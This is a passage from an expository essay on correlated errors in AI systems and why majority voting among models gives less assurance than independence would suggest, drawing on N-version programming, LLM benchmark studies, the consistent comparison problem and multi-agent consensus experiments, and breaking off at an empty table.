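When a question has 100 possible wrong answers, two mistaken systems almost never give the same one. This is the best argument for asking open questions, because a free-text answer can be wrong in far more ways than the three that a four-option multiple-choice question allows.

The third row shows that comparator errors can easily remove that advantage. Wrong answers really match on less than 0.1% of questions, but false merges occur on about 2.5%, so nearly all the misleading agreement comes from the comparator. Most of these merges pair a right answer with a wrong one. A program that picked one of the two answers at random would be right about 97% of the time. False splits do less damage here. If they affect right and wrong answers equally, they make agreement less common without making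 it less reliable.

In the last row, each system is still right on 70% of questions. Because their mistakes now fall on the same questions, they are also right together more often, and they agree on 72% of questions instead of about 50%. This higher rate of agreement does not mean that the systems have become more reliable, and an answer they agree on is now wrong one time in six.

Adding more systems helps less when errors are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives a standard formula for the effective number of voters:

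$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two systems' votes, counting each vote as right or wrong. In the last row it is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. Five such systems are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more systems never raises that above 1.9. The formula describes how much the vote count varies, not the chance that the vote is right, but it shows how quickly the benefit of extra votes shrinks.

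### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence premise on software. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same program without contacting one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to authorise the launch of an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis found that a few kinds of fault, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

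In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

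To predict how often independent programs would fail together, they used each program's own failure rate. If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

$$P_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

The two terms subtracted from one are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one fails. The formula predicted coincident failures on about 115 inputs, but they occurred on 429, 3.7 times as many.

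Using different agents did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. A smaller group of failures involved a numerical tolerance rather than a plain mistake.

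Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The vote never failed in 68% of the groups, while 56% of the single programs never failed.

The drop in the average overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting would have done far better if the 48 programs had failed independently. The 115 predicted coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, come to about 0.1 per pair. A triple contains three pairs, so it would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131.

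The counts are consistent with voting having removed the mistakes that only one member of a triple made and kept every mistake that two members shared. Eighteen programs each failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and no triple failed on more than 419. Suppose all 18 shared a fault that affects the same 419 inputs, and no other failures coincided. Then the 31% of triples that contain at least two of the 18 would fail on 419 inputs each, and the rest would fail on none. The average triple would fail on 131 inputs, which matches the observed average.

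### How much of the gain remains

The launch program is a single task with unusually tricky geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they should share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures on average if their failures are independent. For the average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would predict. On inputs chosen to test extreme cases, the figure was 71.8%.

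This prediction assumes that all tests are equally hard. If some are harder than others, two programs may fail the same test for unrelated reasons. Whether the reasons are related matters for finding faults, but shared failures make a vote less reliable either way.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Different failures are therefore weak evidence of independent reasoning. The same may be true of free-text answers that share a misreading of the question but reach different conclusions.

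Majority voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. To judge the size of this gain, Nogueira and colleagues divided it by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, but only 0.27 and 0.24 when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Using different models is therefore a better way to get more independent votes than rewording the prompt.

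No combination beat the best single model, though. The most reliable pair reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 0.98 alone. The study did not include the largest models available.

### Shared mistakes in answers to questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models give the same wrong answers. They used hundreds of models' responses to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option.

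On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two systems that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% for random choices. On the other, where most questions had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, versus 13%. More options seem to spread out the mistakes, but much less than random choice would. The 60% in the last row of the worked example matches the first leaderboard. Using 42% instead would raise the chance that two agreeing systems are right from 83% to about 88%.

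Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more mistakes, but so did some apparently unrelated models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. Including both in a vote would be almost like counting one system twice.

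Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. The result for Sonnet 4.6 was similar. Gpt-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key.

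Shared errors can cancel out the benefit of a large group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that no unsupervised method of combining the answers could recover the correct ones that the vote missed, but its result shows only that counting every model equally failed to recover them.

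Unlike the lease question, all these questions came with a list of options, which probably makes shared mistakes more common. Test writers choose wrong options that are tempting, and models may favour options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions.

Evidence from open questions is more mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates without giving them any options. Samples from one model varied independently around that model's average answer to a question, but the average could be far off, and every sample shared that error.

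Different models also shared this kind of error. The correlation between two models' average errors on the same questions was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the paper limited the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. If the errors had been independent, combining 15 models should have reduced this kind of error by a factor of √15, or 3.87. In two of the paper's tests, the actual factors were 1.00 and 1.04, which is almost no reduction.

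In computer code, how often models make the same mistake depends on the type of mistake. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined invented names in Rust code and found that 55% of invented modules appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. The paper suggests that gaps in training data lead different models to similar confusions about modules, while other inventions depend more on the context. By analogy, systems might invent the same plausible statute about leases but different details about how it applies.

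*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, measured how often two models gave false answers to the same questions. The overlap was 65.8% for two DeepSeek models but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. The overlap does not measure whether the models gave the same false answer.

The most favourable result comes from *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), which scored free-text answers by their similarity to reference texts. Two models' scores correlated at only 0.21 to 0.54, so questions that were hard for one model were not always hard for another. But similarity is a poor measure of correctness, because an answer can resemble the reference and still get the key fact wrong.

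None of these measurements shows how often two long answers from different systems make the same false claim. The 83% in the worked example therefore illustrates the effect shared errors can have, but it is not an estimate for advice such as the lease answers.

### Whether better models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. One possible reason is that good models no longer make careless mistakes, which vary from model to model, but still get misleading questions wrong, and these lead many models to the same wrong answer. If this continues, the wrong answers that systems still share will become harder to detect as the systems improve.

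In contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure, and the low overlap for GPT-5 in *HalluScore* looks similar. But the measures differ. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether the wrong answers matched. *HalluScore* counted failures on the same questions, and that overlap can be low simply because one model makes few mistakes. Two strong models could therefore rarely fail on the same question but still give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

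### How often a unanimous answer is wrong

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, combined the premises in one formula. It gives the probability that all *M* models agree on the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. *s* is the probability that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that other models also tend to give. The formula assumes that all other wrong answers differ from one another.

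The last row of the worked example corresponds to *a* = 0.7, *ρ* = 0.52 and *s* = 0.77. Liu's model can extend it to larger groups.

| Number of systems | All right | All give the same wrong answer | Right, given unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12% | 83% |
| 3 | 54% | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 51% | 5% | 91% |

An answer that four systems agree on is more likely to be correct than one that only two agree on, but the likelihood is still below the 94% for two independent systems with only three possible wrong answers.

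Liu tested the formula on four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. All four gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, which have ten options, to 3.0% of GPQA questions, and to none of the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The rate on OlympiadBench, another set of mathematics problems, was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA, although Liu concludes that shared errors are near zero in mathematics.

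These rates are shares of all questions, so they understate the risk of trusting a unanimous answer. On MMLU-Pro, the plurality answer was right on 45.8% of questions, so all four models were right together on at most that share. At least 24% of their unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

On very hard questions, unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 29% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

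The same paper tried to separate right from wrong agreement by asking the question again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no new evidence, changed none of 746 unanimous answers. The new evidence therefore mattered, but the test missed most errors. Even at the most favourable of these rates, about 74% of the MedXpertQA answers that did not change would be wrong.

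When all samples from one model have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, but word probabilities can still help identify false answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* found that, on six of seven datasets, these probabilities typically indicated less certainty when the unanimous answer was false. However, depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the false unanimous answers were more certain by this measure than a typical true one.

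### The comparator's share of the errors

Measured agreement also depends on the fourth premise. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits by Lamb and colleagues in which a judge model grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of its errors were false splits of long-winded refusals. In the worked example, false splits did less harm than false merges, which caused almost all the misleading agreement. Long answers with conditions, such as those about the lease, may produce a different mix of errors.

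Adding more judges may not improve the comparator much, because judges share mistakes too. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models decide whether answers were correct. Ten juries drawn from the five best judges were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time, while the single model Phi-4 was right 89.55% of the time with a third of the computation. Deciding whether two answers match is a different task. But if all the judges on a panel overlook C's first-year rule, the panel will report the same false merge with more confidence.

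### What mixing models gains

Till and colleagues used their mixed teams to choose answers as well as to detect false ones. They drew the teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions about reasoning, general knowledge and specialist knowledge. They compared each team's vote with a vote among the same number of samples from each member alone.

Voting produced the following average improvements in accuracy for the 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. The improvements are relative, so a 1.3% improvement on a score of 80 is about one point.

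| Compared with | Average improvement | Teams that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The team's best member | 1.3% | 92% |
| Its median member | 3.7% | 99% |
| Its worst member | 9.7% | 100% |

When nobody knows which model suits the questions, the median model is the fairest comparison, and mixing models mainly protects against choosing a poor one. If the best model is known, mixing adds little.

Agreement was more useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. Till and colleagues had the method abstain on a growing share of questions, starting with those where team members disagreed most, and averaged its accuracy as that share grew. By this measure, all 586 teams beat their best member, by 2.7% on average. A team can therefore be worth using even if its answers are hardly more accurate than its best member's, as long as someone is available to handle the questions it leaves unanswered.

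The choice of models affects how well a team can tell right answers from wrong ones. Among teams chosen only because their members were evenly matched, regardless of strength, 68% did this better than their best member. Weaker models' answers often differed from correct ones, which made the correct answers look doubtful. Teams of strong models did better. Till and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so its samples agree on a false answer, while a different model may still answer differently.

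That objection helps only if the other systems don't share the mistake. Till and colleagues note that on specialist questions, several models that learned the same falsehood can outvote one expert model. If most of the systems that answer the lease question have learned a general rule about notice periods, and only one has learned the local exception, asking more systems that have learned only the general rule will make the wrong answer look better supported.

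## Why correct systems can still reach different decisions

Systems can give different answers even when none of them has made a mistake, because a rule with a sharp cut-off can turn a tiny difference between two results into completely different actions. Several systems can also give the same wrong answer.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1987) described this difficulty in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, and published a journal article with the same title in 1989. Knight and Leveson had also run the 1986 experiment with missile-launch programs. The problem arises in five steps:

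1. Several correct programs calculate the same quantity by different routes.
2. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the programs' results differ slightly.
3. The specification tells each program to compare its result with a cut-off, and to do one thing above it and another below.
4. For some inputs, the cut-off lies between the results.
5. The programs then follow different instructions, and their final outputs may have nothing in common.

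Two programs can add the same three numbers correctly and still reach different decisions. On a standard computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If the rule is "act if the total is above 0.6", the program that adds in the first order acts and the other doesn't.

With three programs and one cut-off, a vote still works because at least two programs must end up on the same side of it. When the results are this close to the cut-off, either action is usually acceptable. A second cut-off can remove the majority. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on fault-tolerant software, gives an example. Three programs calculate 99.9999, 100.0001 and 100.0002, and the first cut-off is 100. The last two go on to a further calculation with a cut-off of 50, and get 49.9999 and 50.0001. All three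 programs have now taken different paths. Each output may be acceptable, but no two match, so the voter reports a failure that a single program would not have had.

The chance of a split depends on how far apart the results are. If a quantity varies evenly over a range *R*, and two correct programs differ by *d*, then

$$\Pr(\text{the cut-off falls between them}) \approx \frac{d}{R}$$

For heights of up to 10,000 metres and a difference of a millionth of a metre, that is one comparison in ten billion. Real inputs are rarely spread so evenly, and there is no general way to estimate the probability, according to the textbook chapter.

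### Why rounding fails

Rounding results before comparing them can create a disagreement instead of removing one. Suppose the rule is "act if above 100.000" and two programs calculate 100.00049 and 100.00051. Without rounding, both programs act. Rounded to three decimal places, the results become 100.000 and 100.001, so only the second program acts.

Rounding helps with other pairs. For example, 99.99996 and 100.00004 both become 100.000, so neither program acts. But rounding only moves the point where the decision changes, from 100.000 to 100.0005. A tolerance has the same effect. If a program acts only when its result exceeds the cut-off by more than 0.01, two results on either side of 100.01 will lead to different decisions.

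Brilliant and colleagues proved that no more sophisticated method of rounding can work. The programs would need a procedure that each could apply to its own result, without communicating, and that always gave the same output for two close inputs. With whole numbers, if any two neighbouring numbers must have the same output, then 1 must have the same output as 2, 2 the same as 3, and so on until every number has the same output, which makes the procedure useless for decisions. Any rule that gives "no" for low numbers and "yes" for high ones has to switch from one to the other at some point, and two correct results can fall on either side of it.

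### A tolerance that caused a disagreement

Ron and colleagues found a related case in 2026 when they had AI coding agents write the missile-launch program. Some of its conditions concern the angle formed by three radar points. A program can measure the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, and check whether it is below 180 − *ε*, where *ε* is a set margin. Alternatively, it can measure the angle on the other side, which is 360 degrees minus the interior angle, and check whether it is above 180 + *ε*. In exact arithmetic, the two checks always give the same result.

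The agents also received a comparison function that treats two numbers as equal if their difference is small relative to their size. Suppose, for illustration, that *ε* is 30 degrees and the tolerance is 0.1%. An interior angle of 149.82 degrees is 0.18 below the cut-off of 150. The tolerance there is 0.15, so the function treats the angle as below the cut-off. The angle on the other side is 210.18 degrees, which is 0.18 above the cut-off of 210. But the tolerance there is 0.21, so the function treats the two as equal and the condition fails.

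Here the two verdicts would differ even if both programs had measured their angles perfectly. The disagreement came from the tolerance, which was meant to absorb small differences. Ron and colleagues counted the programs that used the outer angle, all written by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as faulty because their reference program used the interior angle. But they also describe the specification as ambiguous on this point, so it is debatable whether those programs were wrong.

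### Three ratings of one complaint

Small differences in judgement can also lead to very different written answers. Suppose a company has three AI systems read each complaint, rate its seriousness from 0 to 10 and write a reply. They must escalate any complaint they rate 7 or higher. For one complaint, the ratings are 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. The first system apologises and closes the case, while the other two promise a call from a manager.

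An equivalence judge that reads only the replies will correctly mark the first as different from the others, but the replies don't show that the three systems almost agreed about the complaint. The policy might also grant a refund on escalated complaints when the product was probably faulty. If the last two systems put the chance of a fault at 49% and 51%, the three replies would offer an apology, a call, and a call with a refund, so a vote on them would have no winner.

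The analogy with numerical programs holds for any rule that turns a graded judgement into separate actions. The problem is likely to be much more common with text, because AI systems' ratings differ by far more than rounding error. If complaints are spread evenly over the ten-point scale, ratings that span 0.2 points will fall on both sides of the cut-off for about 2% of complaints, and ratings that span a full point will do so for about 10%.

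The analogy gives less support to the idea that all the systems are correct. A numerical program approximates an exact value, and engineers can often calculate how large its error could be. A complaint's seriousness has no exact value, so we can't show in the same way that ratings of 6.9 and 7.1 are both right. The first system may have rated the complaint lower because it missed that the customer was injured.

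A language model may also reach its decision without comparing the rating with 7. It could decide first and then write a rating that fits, so the rating wouldn't explain the decision. If the model samples its words at random, it may rate the same complaint 6.9 on one run and 7.1 on the next, while an ordinary program would repeat its result.

### Other causes of disagreement

Some questions have several correct answers, even when no value is close to a cut-off. The equation *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, so two correct programs may return different answers. Engineers call these "multiple correct results". *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* (Pullum, 1993) lists three causes: the consistent comparison problem, limited numerical precision, and problems with more than one solution.

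Averaging is reasonable for two slightly different measurements, but not for two different correct answers. If an equation's solutions are 2 and 3, their average, 2.5, doesn't solve it. A better approach is to ask for all the solutions, or to specify which one to return, such as the smallest. Similarly, "Name a city in France" could be changed to ask for the largest city.

Plain errors, such as the oversized circles in many of the launch programs, can occur whether or not the result is close to a cut-off. A cut-off can hide an error when the right and wrong results lead to the same decision.

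| Cause | Example | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent comparison problem | Ratings of 6.9 and 7.1 with a cut-off of 7 | Compare the ratings as well as the replies |
| Several correct answers | Solutions of 2 and 3 to one equation | Test each answer separately |
| Sensitivity to wording | One system escalates a complaint but not a paraphrase of it | Give the system several versions |
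| Plain error | A circle drawn with the wrong formula | Recalculate by a method known to be right |

### When one system changes its own decision

The consistent comparison problem concerns different systems given the same input. A single system can also change its decision when someone rewords the input without changing the facts. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) had eight models choose between competing values in five versions of each scenario, with random sampling turned off. Depending on the model, all five choices matched in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

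The paper also reports that at least three of the five choices matched in every case, and presents this as evidence of stable preferences. However, if each choice had only two options, as the pairs of values suggest, at least three of any five must match, even if the choices were random.

The choices were least consistent when the two values were closely related, such as security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all), and most consistent when they were far apart. We would expect this if rewording shifts a model's judgement slightly and so changes its choice mainly when the judgement is already close.

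*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured how writing style affects decisions about money, using complaints written in several styles with the same facts. In one of two sets of complaints, GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed between two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time. Another system, Jev, gave a probability of payment, and applying a cut-off to that probability produced decisions that differed 3.3% of the time.

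Under Jev's rule, nearly one payment in five would have been a refusal if the complaint had been written in another style. The decisions differed in 3.3% of pairs, and each of those pairs contains one payment and one refusal. A version picked at random from a random pair therefore has about a 1.65% chance of being paid while the other version is refused. The rule granted money in only 8.6% of cases, and 1.65% is nearly a fifth of that.

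Graded scores varied less between versions than the decisions did, but this did little to make the payments more consistent. Averaging Jev's probability over six orders of the answer options lowered how often its payments differed from 3.3% to 3.2%, which could be chance. In the other set of complaints, Jev's payments differed 2.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini's 6.3%. The paper attributes that gap to the choice of system rather than the use of a graded score.

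Changing the instructions can matter even more than changing the input. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) ran a judge model on 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. The judge reached the same type of verdict in all 17 runs for only 26.4% of the prompts. More runs make full agreement less likely, so this figure isn't comparable with the five-version results above.

Judges that decide whether two answers are equivalent have a milder form of the problem. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), repeating a comparison of two research hypotheses changed none of the judge's 180 verdicts, but reversing the order of the hypotheses changed five. A vote can therefore split because the systems read different versions of a question, or because the judge read their answers in a different order. Giving every system the same text rules out the first cause.

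### Agreeing on the rating first

Brilliant and colleagues proved that no remedy can work if each system applies it alone. The systems can still share their intermediate results, or the program that combines their answers can handle disagreements differently.

The most direct remedy is to combine the systems' ratings into one value before comparing it with the cut-off. In the complaint example, each system would report its rating in a separate field. An ordinary program would take the median, 7.0, and apply the policy once. Every system would then write a reply for an escalated complaint, which would make the replies much easier to compare.

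With a single cut-off and an odd number of systems, taking the median gives the same decision as a vote, because the median is at least 7 exactly when more than half of the ratings are. The median helps with the second cut-off. In the original example, the first system closed the case without considering whether the product was faulty. If all three systems have to estimate the chance of a fault, and the first puts it at 55%, the median of 49%, 51% and 55% is 51%, so the customer gets the refund.

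*Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* calls this approach impractical for numerical programs. Independently written programs may calculate different intermediate values or make their comparisons in a different order, so there may be no common point at which to agree. With AI systems, the prompt writer can require the same ratings from each. This makes the systems somewhat less independent, because they must all break the problem down in the same way. If the policy should have included whether the customer was injured and the prompt doesn't mention it, every system may leave it out.

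Sharing a rating also doesn't make the decision less sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the same three systems rate the complaint 6.8, 6.9 and 7.1 on another day, the median is 6.9 and the case is closed. The systems would be consistent with one another on both days, but a customer who complained twice could get two different answers.

### Flagging close cases

Each system can instead report whether its rating was close to the cut-off. Brilliant and colleagues proposed this kind of confidence signal for numerical programs. The voter ignores the output of any program that signals that its comparison may have been inconsistent, and votes on the rest.

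If correct systems' ratings never differ by more than *d*, each system should flag any rating within *d*/2 of the cut-off. Two unflagged ratings on opposite sides of the cut-off would then differ by more than *d*, so at least one would have to be wrong. One system may still flag a case that another doesn't, because their ratings can fall on either side of the flagged zone's edge. This is harmless because the voter discards the flagged result instead of counting it against the other one.

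Excluding flagged ratings leaves fewer systems in the vote. With *d* = 0.2, the ratings 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 are all in the flagged zone, so there is nothing left to vote on. With ratings of 6.9, 7.0 and 8.5, only the third system's vote remains, and there is no other vote to reveal a mistake in it. For AI systems, we also don't know *d*, so somebody has to estimate it from past ratings that people have checked.

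Flagging works best when the disagreement is brief. In a control system that keeps no record of earlier inputs, the measurements usually move away from the cut-off within moments, and the programs agree again. A system with memory may take longer. In the textbook chapter's example, aircraft programs that choose a flight mode according to height may briefly choose different modes, but further measurements will bring them back into agreement. In contrast, a program that decides a sensor has failed, and ignores it from then on, may never agree with the others again. The chapter's only practical suggestion for such cases is to switch to a backup or fail-safe system.

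AI agents that keep notes between tasks could get stuck in disagreement in the same way. If one agent puts the chance that a customer is lying at 51% and records the customer as dishonest, while another puts it at 49% and records nothing, they may treat every later complaint from that customer differently. If the agents recorded their estimates instead of their verdicts, and rechecked them when new evidence arrived, they could come to agree again.

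### Using a middle band

A company can also change the policy to handle close cases separately. For example, it could close complaints rated below 6.5, escalate those above 7.5 and send the rest to a person.

This creates two cut-offs instead of one, and the consistent comparison problem occurs at both. For example, the same complaint would go to a person if rated 7.49 but straight to a manager if rated 7.51. But those two outcomes are much closer to each other than an apology and an escalation. For one system to apologize and another to escalate, their ratings would now have to be more than one point apart, which is a better reason to suspect a mistake.

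If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a one-point band sends 10% of complaints to a person. The share will be higher if many complaints are moderately serious. A wider band prevents more contradictions but takes more staff time. The people who handle these cases may also disagree.

Moving a single cut-off takes less effort but reduces disagreement much less. When *Same Facts, Different Remedy* shifted Jev's cut-off enough to change the share of complaints that received money by one percentage point, decisions still differed between versions 3.0% to 3.5% of the time, because different complaints were now near the cut-off.

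*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* found a similar limit for comparators when it compared an equivalence judge with two methods that use thresholds, one based on words and one on embeddings. The three methods gave the same verdict on 85% to 89% of pairs. None of the thresholds tested made them agree completely, so some of the disagreement must come from what the methods measure.

### A separate acceptance test

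The consensus recovery block combines voting with an acceptance test, which checks whether an output meets the requirements. It takes a vote first, and if no output wins, it tests the outputs and returns one that passes. In *Fault-Tolerant Software Reliability Modeling*, Scott, Gault and McAllister (1987) compared it mathematically with voting alone and with testing alone.

The method suits the consistent comparison problem because several of the conflicting outputs may be acceptable. For the three replies in the complaint example, the test could check that each is polite, answers the complaint and promises nothing outside the policy. If more than one passes, the program can return any of them. Likewise, for the equation with two solutions, a program can check each solution by substituting it into the equation.

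In *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, Vouk and McAllister (1991) tested the method on 20 independently written programs, which often failed together. They combined the programs in groups of three, five and seven, ran each group on 500 random inputs, and used another of the 20 programs as the acceptance test.

In one group of three programs, a vote could not settle 291 of the 500 inputs because all three outputs differed. At least two programs gave the right output on only the other 209. At least one output was right in 289 of the 291 unsettled cases, but choosing at random found it only about 30% of the time. An acceptance test could do much better.

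The consensus recovery block was usually the most reliable method. But when the programs in a group differed greatly in quality, the best program alone beat every method of combining them. This matches the finding that mixing language models adds little when someone already knows which one is best.

The consensus recovery block can't catch a wrong answer that wins the vote, because it tests answers only when none wins. With two possible outputs and an odd number of systems, one output always wins, so the test is never used. Vouk and McAllister also tried acceptance voting, which tests every output first and votes only on those that pass. This can remove wrong answers before the vote, but a poor test may also discard good ones, and acceptance voting was generally less reliable than the consensus recovery block.

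For free text, the main difficulty is finding a test that is more than another opinion. A program can check a solution to an equation, but a model that checks whether a complaint deserved escalation has to rate the complaint's seriousness itself. If it rates the complaint 6.95, it will reject reasonable replies from two of the three systems.

### Exchanging answers over several rounds

The systems could also read one another's answers and try to agree. The system that gave 6.9 might then revise its rating after reading that the others gave 7.0 and 7.1. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models reach agreement when there is nothing to disagree about.

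In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The game counted as a success only if all the agents then held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. No number was better than any other, so the agents had no reason to resist agreement.

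They ran 600 games without hostile agents, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in groups of four, eight and 16.

| Games without hostile agents | Successful |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning that some agents might be hostile | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

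Most failures happened because the agents ran out of time, and few because they settled on an invalid number. Adding hostile agents to groups of eight mainly prevented agreement, and rarely led the others to a bad result.

An ordinary program could do this task easily. If every agent sees the same list of starting numbers, each can take the lowest, and they all agree after one exchange. The task becomes difficult when the models have to choose the rule themselves.

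*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a fixed rule would help agents agree. Fifteen cooperative agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, played games in which they tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Some games included hostile agents, which proposed very high or very low numbers to prevent agreement. In the filtered version, a program removed the *n* highest and *n* lowest proposals before each cooperative agent saw them, where *n* was the number of hostile agents.

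The table gives the share of games in which all the cooperative agents finished with the same number. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile agents | Two, filtered | Four hostile agents | Four, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

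Each figure comes from only ten games, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but the benefit of filtering is too large to be chance. According to a classic theorem, agreement is possible if the total number of agents is at least one more than three times the number of hostile agents. With 15 cooperative agents, a suitable procedure can therefore reach agreement despite up to seven hostile ones, but the unfiltered models often failed with two.

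Giving the unfiltered agents more rounds didn't reliably help. With two hostile agents, they agreed in 40% of games after ten rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30. Filtering helped even without hostile agents. When the program removed six numbers from each end, success rose from 60% to 100%, probably because each agent then saw only a few numbers near the middle.

The test favoured the filter because the hostile agents aimed for the extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an agent proposing misleading numbers within the normal range could get past it. Filtering also has no direct equivalent for free-text answers, which have no highest or lowest value.

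Larger and newer models would probably agree more often than these did. But the tasks in both studies had no correct answer, so neither study measured whether the agents agreed on one. For the complaint, an exchange between the systems is useful if it alerts the first system to an injury it overlooked. If the first system only moves from 6.9 to 7.0 to match the others, the reply changes without any new reason, and the three ratings are no longer independent evidence. Taking the median of the original ratings achieves the same agreement in one step and keeps those ratings on record.

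### When to abstain

If the systems still disagree, the program can abstain. Requiring more agreement means it answers fewer questions, and how many errors this prevents depends on why the systems make errors.

Suppose five systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, all five make the same mistake on 10% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

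| Votes needed to answer | Independent: answered | Independent: wrong | Shared mistakes: answered | Shared mistakes: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
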